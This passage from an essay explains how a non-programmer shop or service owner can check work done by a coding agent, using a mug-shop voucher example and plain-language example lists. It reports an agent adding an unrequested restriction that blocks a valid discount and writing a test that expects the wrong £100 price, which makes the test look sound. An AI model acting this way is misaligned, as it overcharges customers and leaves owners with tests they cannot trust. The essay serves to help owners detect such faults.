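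Recreating a failure does not solve the problem either. Suppose a returning customer orders £100 of mugs with a 10% voucher. The correct price is £90, but the agent has added a restriction that blocks the discount, and its test expects £100. If the owner removes the restriction to check whether the test fails, it does, because the price is now £90. It therefore looks like a good test, even though it expects the wrong price.

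The best reply to the objection is that expected results can come from outside the agent, from older tests, a working original, written project rules or public standards. The comparison with 84 public items gave the healthcare operator 15 gaps to consider that her own experience had not revealed. Where only the owner knows what is right, she can review a list of examples in plain language. If she saw "second order, same voucher: £100", she would know at once that the price should be £90.

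This takes knowledge of the shop, not of programming, and a few dozen examples take only minutes to read. But the list doesn't cover cases nobody thought to include, and an owner who has never dealt with backups may not think to ask for one to be restored. Someone who knows how such systems fail can still find problems by reading part of the code, such as an unfinished placeholder that the agent marked in a comment.
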